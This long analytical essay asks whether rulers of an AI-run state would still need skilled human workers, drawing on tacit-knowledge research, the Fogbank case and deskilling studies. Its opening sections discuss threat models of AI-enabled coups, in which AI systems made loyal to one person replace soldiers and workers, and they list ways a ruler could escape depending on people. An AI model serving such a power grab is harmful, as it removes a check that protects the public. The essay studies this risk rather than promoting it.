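# Can an Automated State Run Without Skilled Workers? Maintenance, Repair and Hands-On Knowledge

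## Why rulers of automated states might still need skilled workers

An automated state is one whose administration, key industries and security forces run mainly on machines and AI. No such state exists today. The idea interests people who study political power because of an old observation that rulers can do very little alone. They need officials to collect taxes and soldiers to keep order, and either group can refuse.

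Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, based his account of politics on rulers' need for cooperation. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on the cooperation of the governed, including punishment, since police and soldiers have to carry it out. Sharp added that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed, so a ruler who wants to watch everybody needs many people to do it.

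### The claim that AI removes the need for people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could break this link. Like Sharp, they start from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through society. But AI systems could do the work of all these people, and developers could make these systems loyal to a single person. A ruler with such a workforce would not have to win over the army, and strikes would lose their force because machines would replace the strikers. The ruler could later discard even the allies who had helped in the coup.

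In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how military rulers in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through much of society, because the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He said that sufficiently powerful AI might replace everyone else.

Anthropic, an AI company, shares this worry. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the need for many people's cooperation as a natural check on power grabs, which advanced AI could remove. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a grab requires, and to refuse to help. In a passage quoted by The Health Care Blog, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise writes that today's autocracies can only be as repressive as the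 people who carry out their orders allow.

All this depends, as Forethought acknowledges, on AI controlling robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual laborers. Such robots still need significant technological progress. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and might cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. But an hourly cost is only informative if the robot can do the job and somebody keeps it working.

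### The skeptical reply

The skeptics' case comes down to four premises.

1. The machines that an automated state runs on will fail.
2. Repairing them takes hands at the site of the fault, and know-how to guide the hands.
3. Robots cannot yet supply both.
4. The people who can supply both are hard to replace.

If all four hold, the state is in a condition of skilled dependence: it would fail or decline if particular trained people stopped working on it. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, argued over most of this ground. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Timothy B. Lee writes about technology for the publication Understanding AI, and is the more skeptical of the two.)

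Machines fail, but the failures might not matter to a ruler with enough spares to leave broken machines unrepaired. Lee granted a similar point, that if an AI civilization needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. But Lee argues that it would need many millions, and that weekly breakdowns would be ruinous at that scale.

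If AI systems could supply the know-how, rulers would still need people to do physical work, but almost anyone could do it. In AI-directed labor, people do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI system. Cotra raised the possibility that people with no special training could work this way, wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could arrive a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. How much know-how an AI system could pass on this way depends on how much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not put into words, or cannot.

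Lee says robots still lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control, and it is easier to get a robot to dance than to pick something up without crushing it. He also says they lack endurance. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth having, however deft it is. Cotra leans toward thinking that the bodies are closer to adequate and that control software is the main limit, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful rather suddenly. Either way, the premise that rulers need skilled workers becomes false once robots can diagnose and fix faults that nobody planned for, including faults in other robots, since repair robots break too.

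Lee imagined every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks stayed. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a generally capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If either happens, the specialists will no longer be so hard to replace. The same would be true if newcomers turned out to need months of training rather than years. Lee's estimate of decades is an intuition, and Lee admitted to not knowing the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

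The word "yet" in the third premise matters because Forethought describes a world in which robots can do the work, while the skeptics describe the time before that. Both could be right. They would then disagree about how long that time lasts and whether a ruler could stay in power through it.

Rulers' dependence on skilled workers is a weak protection against a coup, because a coup can be over in days and most machinery will run that long without a mechanic. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. If this dependence protects anyone, it does so in the months and years afterwards, when the new rulers are trying to keep power.

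### Four kinds of work, four measures

"Running" a machine covers several jobs that need different people. At a pumping station that supplies a city with water, operating the pumps means opening valves and matching the flow to demand, which software can do. Maintaining them means greasing bearings and changing seals on a schedule, before anything goes wrong. Repairing an unexpected fault requires someone to work out the cause first, for example when a pump shakes and shuts itself off although every reading looks normal. Building a replacement pump takes foundries, motor factories and their suppliers.

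Success in automating one of these jobs is poor evidence about the others. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks. The robots worked, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not know exactly why, but suspects that the causes are thin profits, the human labor needed for upkeep, and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair. Lee guesses that chip factories are similar, and that machines probably do most of the routine work already, while people remain because the machines sometimes need fixing.

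Building replacements requires by far the most people. Lee observed that if a part depends on a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots there cannot. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) considers the extreme case of AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves if all people were gone. A ruler can manage with far less self-sufficiency as long as the rest of the world keeps selling spare parts.

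A ruler's dependence on skilled workers can be measured by how many the system needs, how skilled they must be, how quickly the ruler could replace them, and how long the system would run without them.

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many people are needed, even for the AI industry itself. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and called for someone to map the whole production chain and count them. Lee first said that a society under AI direction would need tens of millions of human bodies, then declined to choose between millions and hundreds of millions. These figures are for worldwide production, so a single state that imports its chips would need fewer people of its own. Even a rough order of magnitude matters politically. Cotra noted that once the requirement falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors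 could be enough.

Workers' skill ranges from being able to follow spoken instructions to having ten years' engineering experience with one model of turbine. The time a system can run without its specialists is most useful when compared with the time needed to train new ones. If the system can run for eighteen months and training takes a year, the ruler can dismiss the whole staff and lose little, provided somebody is left to teach. If the system can run for only a year and training takes eighteen months, the same dismissal leads to six months of failure.

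### Failure, repair and availability

Engineers describe the reliability of a machine with two averages. The mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. The mean time to repair is the average time from a failure until the machine works again, and it includes noticing the fault, finding the cause and waiting for parts. Availability is the share of time that the machine works:

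$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{mean time between failures}}{\text{mean time between failures} + \text{mean time to repair}}$$

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 hours between failures and a resident crew takes 10 hours to fix it. The pump is then available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or about 99%. If the crew leaves and an outside contractor needs 500 hours to arrive, find the fault and repair it, availability drops to 1,000/1,500, or about 67%, even though the pump is no less reliable. Availability depends only on the ratio of running time to repair time, so a ruler who wanted 99% without the crew would need a pump that ran fifty times as long between failures (50,000 hours, or nearly six years).

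This problem is worse when many machines must all work at once. If a city needs ten such pumps, and they fail independently, all ten work about 91% of the time with the crew and less than 2% of the time without it. Adding a second pump to a station that needs only one raises the share of time it works without a crew from 67% to about 89%.

Skill affects the formula only through the repair time. The average repair time can mislead, because most faults are routine but a few are very hard to diagnose. If one of those occurs when nobody is left who can diagnose it, the repair time has no upper limit.

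### Dependence without bargaining power

A ruler's need for skilled workers does not by itself enable them to constrain the ruler. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats power between two parties as a matter of how much each depends on the other, and the workers may depend on the ruler for their wages, their housing and their families' safety. A grid may also need two thousand engineers without needing any particular one, so an engineer who refused to work alone among them would lose everything while the rest kept the grid running.

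Sharp argued that withdrawing cooperation works when many people do it together and keep it up under punishment. To do that, they need organizations of their own. Without such organizations, a united ruling group can deal with its opponents one at a time. A group of only forty specialists can easily agree on a plan, but a security service can also watch all of them or pay them very well to stay loyal.

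Even if rulers of automated states still need skilled workers, that need preserves only part of the old check on power. In Ghana, the rulers needed much of society. A ruler who needs only turbine mechanics doesn't have that reason to care what teachers or shopkeepers think, and no longer relies on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

### A ruler's ways out

A ruler who understands all this will try to escape it, and there are at least five ways to try.

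Designing for less repair means using sealed units, spare capacity, and parts that someone can swap whole without understanding how they work. This costs money and moves some of the dependence to the factory that makes the parts. Design can also make up for robots' clumsiness. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs.

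If robots work, they would free rulers from needing skilled workers more completely than any other option. But Lee expects that for a long time, specialized machines will do 95% to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest, so rulers would still need some workers, though fewer.

Workers directed by AI need less skill, but the ruler still needs just as many of them. AI direction is most useful to a ruler who has plenty of obedient people but few trained ones.

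Foreign contractors may well appeal to a ruler because they bring skill without a stake in local politics. But their employer or their government can call them home.

Rulers could also use coercion to weaken the workers' bargaining power, though they would still depend on the workers. Sharp thought coercion would always fall short, because rulers need more than grudging compliance. Repair does seem hard to compel, since a guard cannot easily tell whether a job is taking long because the fault is difficult or because the mechanic is working slowly. But Sharp was stating a general principle, and whether it holds for engineers under guard has to be checked against historical cases.

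A ruler can also combine these approaches. Forcing specialists to work for two years, or paying them very well to do so, might give AI systems enough time to record what they do and learn to replace them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of skill explain why some know-how is hard to write down, but not how much of the work in a power plant depends on it. Studies of people can measure whether operators lose their skills when machines take over and how much AI guidance helps beginners, usually on tasks short enough for an experiment. A demonstration proves that a robot can do a task, but records of paid work are needed to find out whether it still can after a thousand hours.

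Staffing figures and outage records from working infrastructure bear more directly on the question, because they show how many people the work took and how long repairs lasted. Their weakness is that engineers designed most of these plants assuming people would be around. Cases in which skilled workers left, went on strike or worked under duress are the closest to a direct test, since the workers really were missing or unwilling. But war, sanctions or a shortage of money often occurred at the same time, which makes the effect of losing workers hard to isolate, and most of the cases predate any AI that could have helped. Only forecasts address how long rulers will depend on skilled workers, and Cotra's and Lee's differ by decades even though they looked at much the same robots.

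## Why practical skill is hard to write down

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how far textbooks and practice could replace experienced specialists. Philosophers and sociologists have long studied what books leave out. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that we know more than we can tell. He developed this idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

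### Polanyi's examples

People who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that they may even have an entirely wrong theory of it and go on cycling. People also cannot say how they recognize a face. British police at the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, but the result was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking.

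Medical diagnosis resembles repair work. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought the lists were useless until a student had learned to apply them at the bedside. Tapping a patient's chest and judging the sound takes both a trained hand and a trained ear. A mechanic does something similar when listening to a bearing through the handle of a screwdriver.

Polanyi explained all this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of a thing. A person can attend to it, or rely on it while attending to something else. Someone blindfolded who first uses a stick to feel the way notices it jerking against the palm. With practice, the same person feels the objects that the tip touches and stops noticing the jerks. Nobody can rely on the jerks and examine them at the same time, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Experts who try to describe a skill therefore have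 to describe things they don't normally notice.

Polanyi considered two objections. The first was that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and he agreed that this helps in training. But people had the skill before anyone studied it, and a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover how to combine them. The second was that people do teach skills. Polanyi replied that teaching works only because pupils make an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, and in doing so discover for themselves something the teacher could not tell them.

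Both replies concern human learners. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi stated the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who starts to tip steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn that restores balance depends inversely on the square of the speed:

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the turn, $\theta$ the angle of lean, $v$ the speed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The formula doesn't help a child learn to ride, but a machine may be able to use a rule that people can't. A computer with a tilt sensor and a steering motor can apply this one many times a second, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves.

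### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that others lack it or that it matters. A machine can acquire it once somebody records it.

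Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. A machine could in principle have an equivalent without working the way a person does, but it would need sensors and motors good enough for the job. Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robot hands meet that requirement.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers mean by a glance or a wave. Collins describes individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society, as Taber (2013) reports in a review of the book. He believed that machines lack this knowledge. Language models have since weakened that view, because they learned from text to use words appropriately in context, without growing up among people. But writing is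 the part of social life that people record most fully. If the night crew at a power plant all know that one alarm is oversensitive, there may be no text from which a model could learn this.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins's interest in tacit knowledge goes back to a study of physicists building a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had achieved. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of this skill to seven British laboratories, interviewing people at each and later at the North American laboratories that had helped to pass it on.

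Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned another laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to visit or call again.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described one way that building a laser from a circuit diagram could fail. The diagram showed a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Builders who had only the diagram naturally put this large, heavy component on the bench, which made the wire up to the electrode too long. The wire's inductance, or opposition to rapid changes in current, kept the laser from working. Builders who had seen a working laser knew to make a metal frame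 that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Better instructions would not have solved everything, because even the experienced laboratories did not know which features of the laser mattered. One supplied equations for the exact curve of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. One developer told Collins of having four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A different British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

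Some scientists also withheld information. They welcomed visitors and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed anything they did not know to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth." Engineers ordered by a ruler to train their replacements could withhold knowledge in the same way.

The study is weaker evidence about what a really good manual could do, because the early papers on the laser were mostly meant to establish who had been first. A later article gave scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory began by phoning the people who had written the article, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins published before the result was known. He also did not rule out that a laboratory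 could reinvent the laser without help, since British and French groups had been at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

Where contact is difficult, the delay can be much longer. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. Western laboratories could not repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that the Western laboratories lacked.

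### Copying and losing weapons knowledge

Governments have had far more money than university physicists, and stronger reasons to copy other people's technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections that the tacit knowledge needed to design them can, in a qualified sense, disappear. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who started again would have to repeat something like the original invention, even if the physics textbooks survived.

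*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes for newspaper readers how the bomb spread to other countries. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American design in 1945. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer to copy the American design, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. Countries that later bought ready-made equipment needed time to learn to operate it.

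The Soviet case is a poor measure of the effect of missing skill, because producing the fissile material in a country devastated by war was a huge task in itself. The British case is more informative. Contact with experienced people was not enough there, possibly because a few physicists knew only a small part of what the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had known between them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that a state willing to settle for a much cruder result might achieve it reasonably quickly. How much skill a ruler needs therefore depends partly on how good the result has to be.

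The United States later lost a piece of its own weapons knowledge and had to recover it. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. American plants made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled nearly all the production facilities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

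NNSA decided that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process. But its new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. Despite an emergency effort, the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

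The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret* relays an explanation Los Alamos published in 2009. Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the old material. An impurity in the original turned out to be essential, so they had to change the process to put it back. Fuller records would have helped only if someone in the 1980s had noticed that the impurity mattered.

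Recovery took eight years, but much of that time went to things other than learning. NNSA could have practiced in a small pilot plant it had, but it moved the money to other programs. GAO observed that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. After the plant opened, the work took roughly two and a half years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, argued that poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the lack of trained workers.

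In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that retirements had made the job harder but that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. The agency did recover the process with hardly any of the original people, but it had national laboratories, plenty of money and a surviving pilot plant. It also had time, because the Navy could keep its old warheads in service by replacing aging parts, whereas a city whose only power plant has stopped could not wait two and a half years.

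Los Alamos National Laboratory now works harder to keep what its staff know. In the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), managers describe mentoring as the way to pass on lessons that manuals and databases do not hold. They also describe Terrier, an AI tool that searches more than two million documents. Staff had calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalog and index the laboratory's papers. Such a tool is good at recovering relational knowledge that was written down and then forgotten, but it could not have turned up Fogbank's impurity if nobody had recorded it.

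### Polanyi's paradox and the reply from machine learning

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) used Polanyi's idea to explain which work computers had taken over and which they had not. He gave the name Polanyi's paradox to the difficulty of automating tasks that people can do but cannot explain. Such tasks are hard to automate because a programmer has to spell out every step that a conventional program carries out. Autor quotes Polanyi's remark that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace the skill of a driver.

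Autor also described the main way around the paradox, which is to build machines that learn from human examples. To train a system to recognize faces, engineers collect photographs labeled with the right names. The system starts out guessing. After each batch, a training program measures the errors and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce them, and it repeats this many times. The finished system behaves as though it had a rule for telling faces apart, although no person stated one. Often nobody can extract the rule afterwards either, so the machine's knowledge is about as tacit as the witness's.

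In 2014 Autor still called the obstacles to automating tasks that require adaptability and common sense immense. Since then, machine learning has handled many of Polanyi's own examples. Software recognizes faces, identifies insects from photographs and finds signs of disease in medical scans, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Polanyi's paradox is therefore a much weaker general argument that machines cannot do skilled work. The remaining question is whether enough training examples exist for a given task and whether they contain the right information.

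Examples of frequent tasks are plentiful. A large utility changes thousands of seals a year and soon finds out which ones leak. But a video of a mechanic does not show how hard the mechanic is pressing, which Polanyi's blindfolded walker learned to feel through the stick, so robot developers have to gather such data specially. That takes money and time, but it is an ordinary engineering problem, and the work is worth doing first for the most common tasks.

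**Rare faults** are harder, because each kind supplies few examples even when rare faults as a whole are common. Suppose a country has 40 turbines of the same type. They are subject to 100 different rare faults, each of which strikes a given turbine once in 200 years on average. The country then has 20 rare faults a year to deal with. If faults occur independently, the share of the 100 kinds that engineers have never recorded after $T$ years is

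$$e^{-nT/m}$$

where $n$ is the number of turbines and $m$ the average number of years between faults of one kind on one turbine. After ten years of recording every repair, about 14% of the kinds have still never occurred, so the country can expect two or three faults a year that appear nowhere in its records. An isolated state with only four such turbines would have no example of about 82% of the kinds. Sharing records with other countries would help it a great deal.

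Human experts also have few examples to learn from, and they make up for this partly with experience of other machines. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only previous experience had let him see that the success of another group's laser depended on the inductance of a transformer everyone thought unimportant. Experts also reason from how a machine works and then test their guesses, as the Fogbank engineers must have done when a process that followed the records gave the wrong product. An AI system that can reason about causes could do this too, even with few examples. It would still need a person or machine at the site to take measurements and test its guesses, and each trial on a real turbine takes time.

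Simulations can supply extra examples, but only of faults that somebody understands well enough to simulate. The developer with four contradictory theories of the laser could not have written a reliable simulation of it.

**Knowledge held by a group** cannot be captured by recording one worker. An operator may know that a pump sounds wrong, a fitter may know that the supplier changed the seals last spring, and a planner may know that the two facts are connected. Chip factories and old government software depend on this kind of shared knowledge. Much of it passes through messages, logs and meetings, all of which a state that already monitors its workers could record. But it has to do so while the group is still working together, because once the group has broken up, each member can report only a part and may not know which part the others need.

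### Human learners and machine learners

Most of these cases involve unusually difficult technology. Collins chose to study a laser so new that its inventors did not understand it. Fogbank is famous because restarting production went badly, and restarts that finish on time are rarely audited. Much of the work in a power plant is older and better documented than either case, and manufacturers run courses in it, so newcomers should usually learn it faster than physicists learned to build lasers.

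The historical cases show that practical skill moves slowly from one group to another, and that the new group needs either contact with the old one or a long period of practice. But the learners in all these cases were people, so the cases don't show that machines can never acquire such skill. AI systems can read every document a laboratory owns, which no apprentice can. More importantly, once one AI system has learned a job, its owner can copy it to every plant in the country, whereas each British laboratory had to learn to build the laser for itself, through its own visits and failures.

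Copying works best for what all the plants have in common. It helps less with a pump that has run slightly out of alignment since a bad repair years ago, or a valve that sticks in cold weather. Each site's system would have to learn about these from the people who work there or from its own mistakes. A ruler who wants to avoid the mistakes has to keep the workers until the system has learned from them, and give them a reason to show it everything they know.

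## Studies of how automation and AI guidance change human skill

A ruler who keeps the experienced workers may still lose their skills, because people get worse at work they have stopped doing. Newcomers who never do the work may never become good at it. But AI guidance might also let newcomers do work that used to take years to learn, which would make the loss matter less. Researchers have studied both effects, though more often in pilots, doctors and programmers than in turbine mechanics.

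### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its human operators more important. When a designer thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, the operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Removing the easy parts of their job also makes the hard parts harder.

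Operators now mainly watch the machines, and people are bad at that. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log helps little because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The control system may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, a controller that holds the water level steady will keep opening the inlet valve a little further. The level will look normal until the valve is fully open.

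Operators' skills decay without practice. They lose the sense of timing that lets experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, where inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. They also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by trying things and seeing what happens.

When the automation can't handle a problem, the operators have to take over. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring must act without that preparation. Controlling the plant also takes more skill than usual because it is behaving abnormally, yet the operator is less skilled than before.

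Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The early years of an automated state are therefore a poor test of whether it can do without skilled workers. A ruler who automated the power stations and saw them recover quickly from faults for ten years might decide there was no problem, even though the recoveries could all have been the work of people who learned the job before automation.

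Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable plants may need the most expensive training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

This argument rested on psychology and a few small studies. More than three decades later, Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote that the problems were still unresolved. His paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), supports this with accidents in which operators had trouble with automated systems. Such accidents are evidence that the problem is real, but we can't tell from them how common it is, because nobody investigates the flights on which automation prevented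 a crash.

### Which skills fade in pilots

Autopilots took over much of the handling of airliners decades ago, and researchers can safely switch them off in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots this way, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each pilot flew with the automation on and with various parts of it off, and also navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer.

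The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, although only 2 of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the aids off. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally reports such failures. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in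 their airline's training did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

The study found a weakness but did not show that automation caused it, because it had no comparison group of pilots used to less automation and no test of the same pilots from years earlier. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and suggested that pilots who habitually stop following the computer's work lose the skill. But wandering thoughts could also have caused the errors directly.

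An older experiment makes skill decay more plausible. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months, and then retested them. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and recognizing abnormal situations.

Finer measurements show that handling skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the ideal path while flying a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues had counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, so they could have missed this kind of loss. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen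 (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew five basic maneuvers without automation.

Haslbeck and Hoermann selected their pilots at random, but airlines and pilots had already decided who flew long-haul. The study is therefore observational, and some other difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. If recent practice is what counts, a control room veteran who has only watched screens for the last five of 20 years is a less capable backup than 20 years' experience would suggest.

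Mechanics are in a different position from operators. As long as no robot can change a bearing, mechanics will keep doing it and stay good at it. But if AI takes over finding the cause of a fault, they will lose practice at diagnosis, which is close to the tasks the 747 pilots did worst.

### Losing a skill or losing a habit

Researchers can study how AI guidance affects doctors' skill during colonoscopies on real patients. The doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

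Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

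This was an observational before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations almost doubled. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Three months of using AI might have damaged their skills so badly that AI could not make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that something about the patients or the workload had changed.

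Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian one that found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the six experienced doctors, the share hardly changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this last figure was about the same as the one before AI.

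The two results may be compatible. Researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had lost the habit of searching hard but not the ability, and the habit would return. A crew that recovers after some weeks without AI is a much smaller problem for a ruler than one that needs retraining, though it would still perform worst just after the AI failed.

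Other studies also suggest that AI does no lasting harm to skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes work by Okumura and colleagues, who followed one center for three years and found no decline in performance on examinations done without AI, though the research team included developers of the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians using AI in only one study, the Polish one. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so the question is still open.

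### Newcomers who never learn

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, 26 people had an AI chat assistant as well as web search and documentation, and 26 had only the search and documentation. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the programmer's equivalent of fault diagnosis. The AI group spent about 19.5 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 23, a difference that could be due to chance.

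The title of The Next Web's *Never-skilling* refers to novices never becoming good, as distinct from experts getting worse. One quiz shortly after one task can't show that this happens over a career. But the effect is not limited to one assistant, since *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents, which do more of the work themselves, raised programmers' productivity but harmed their understanding.

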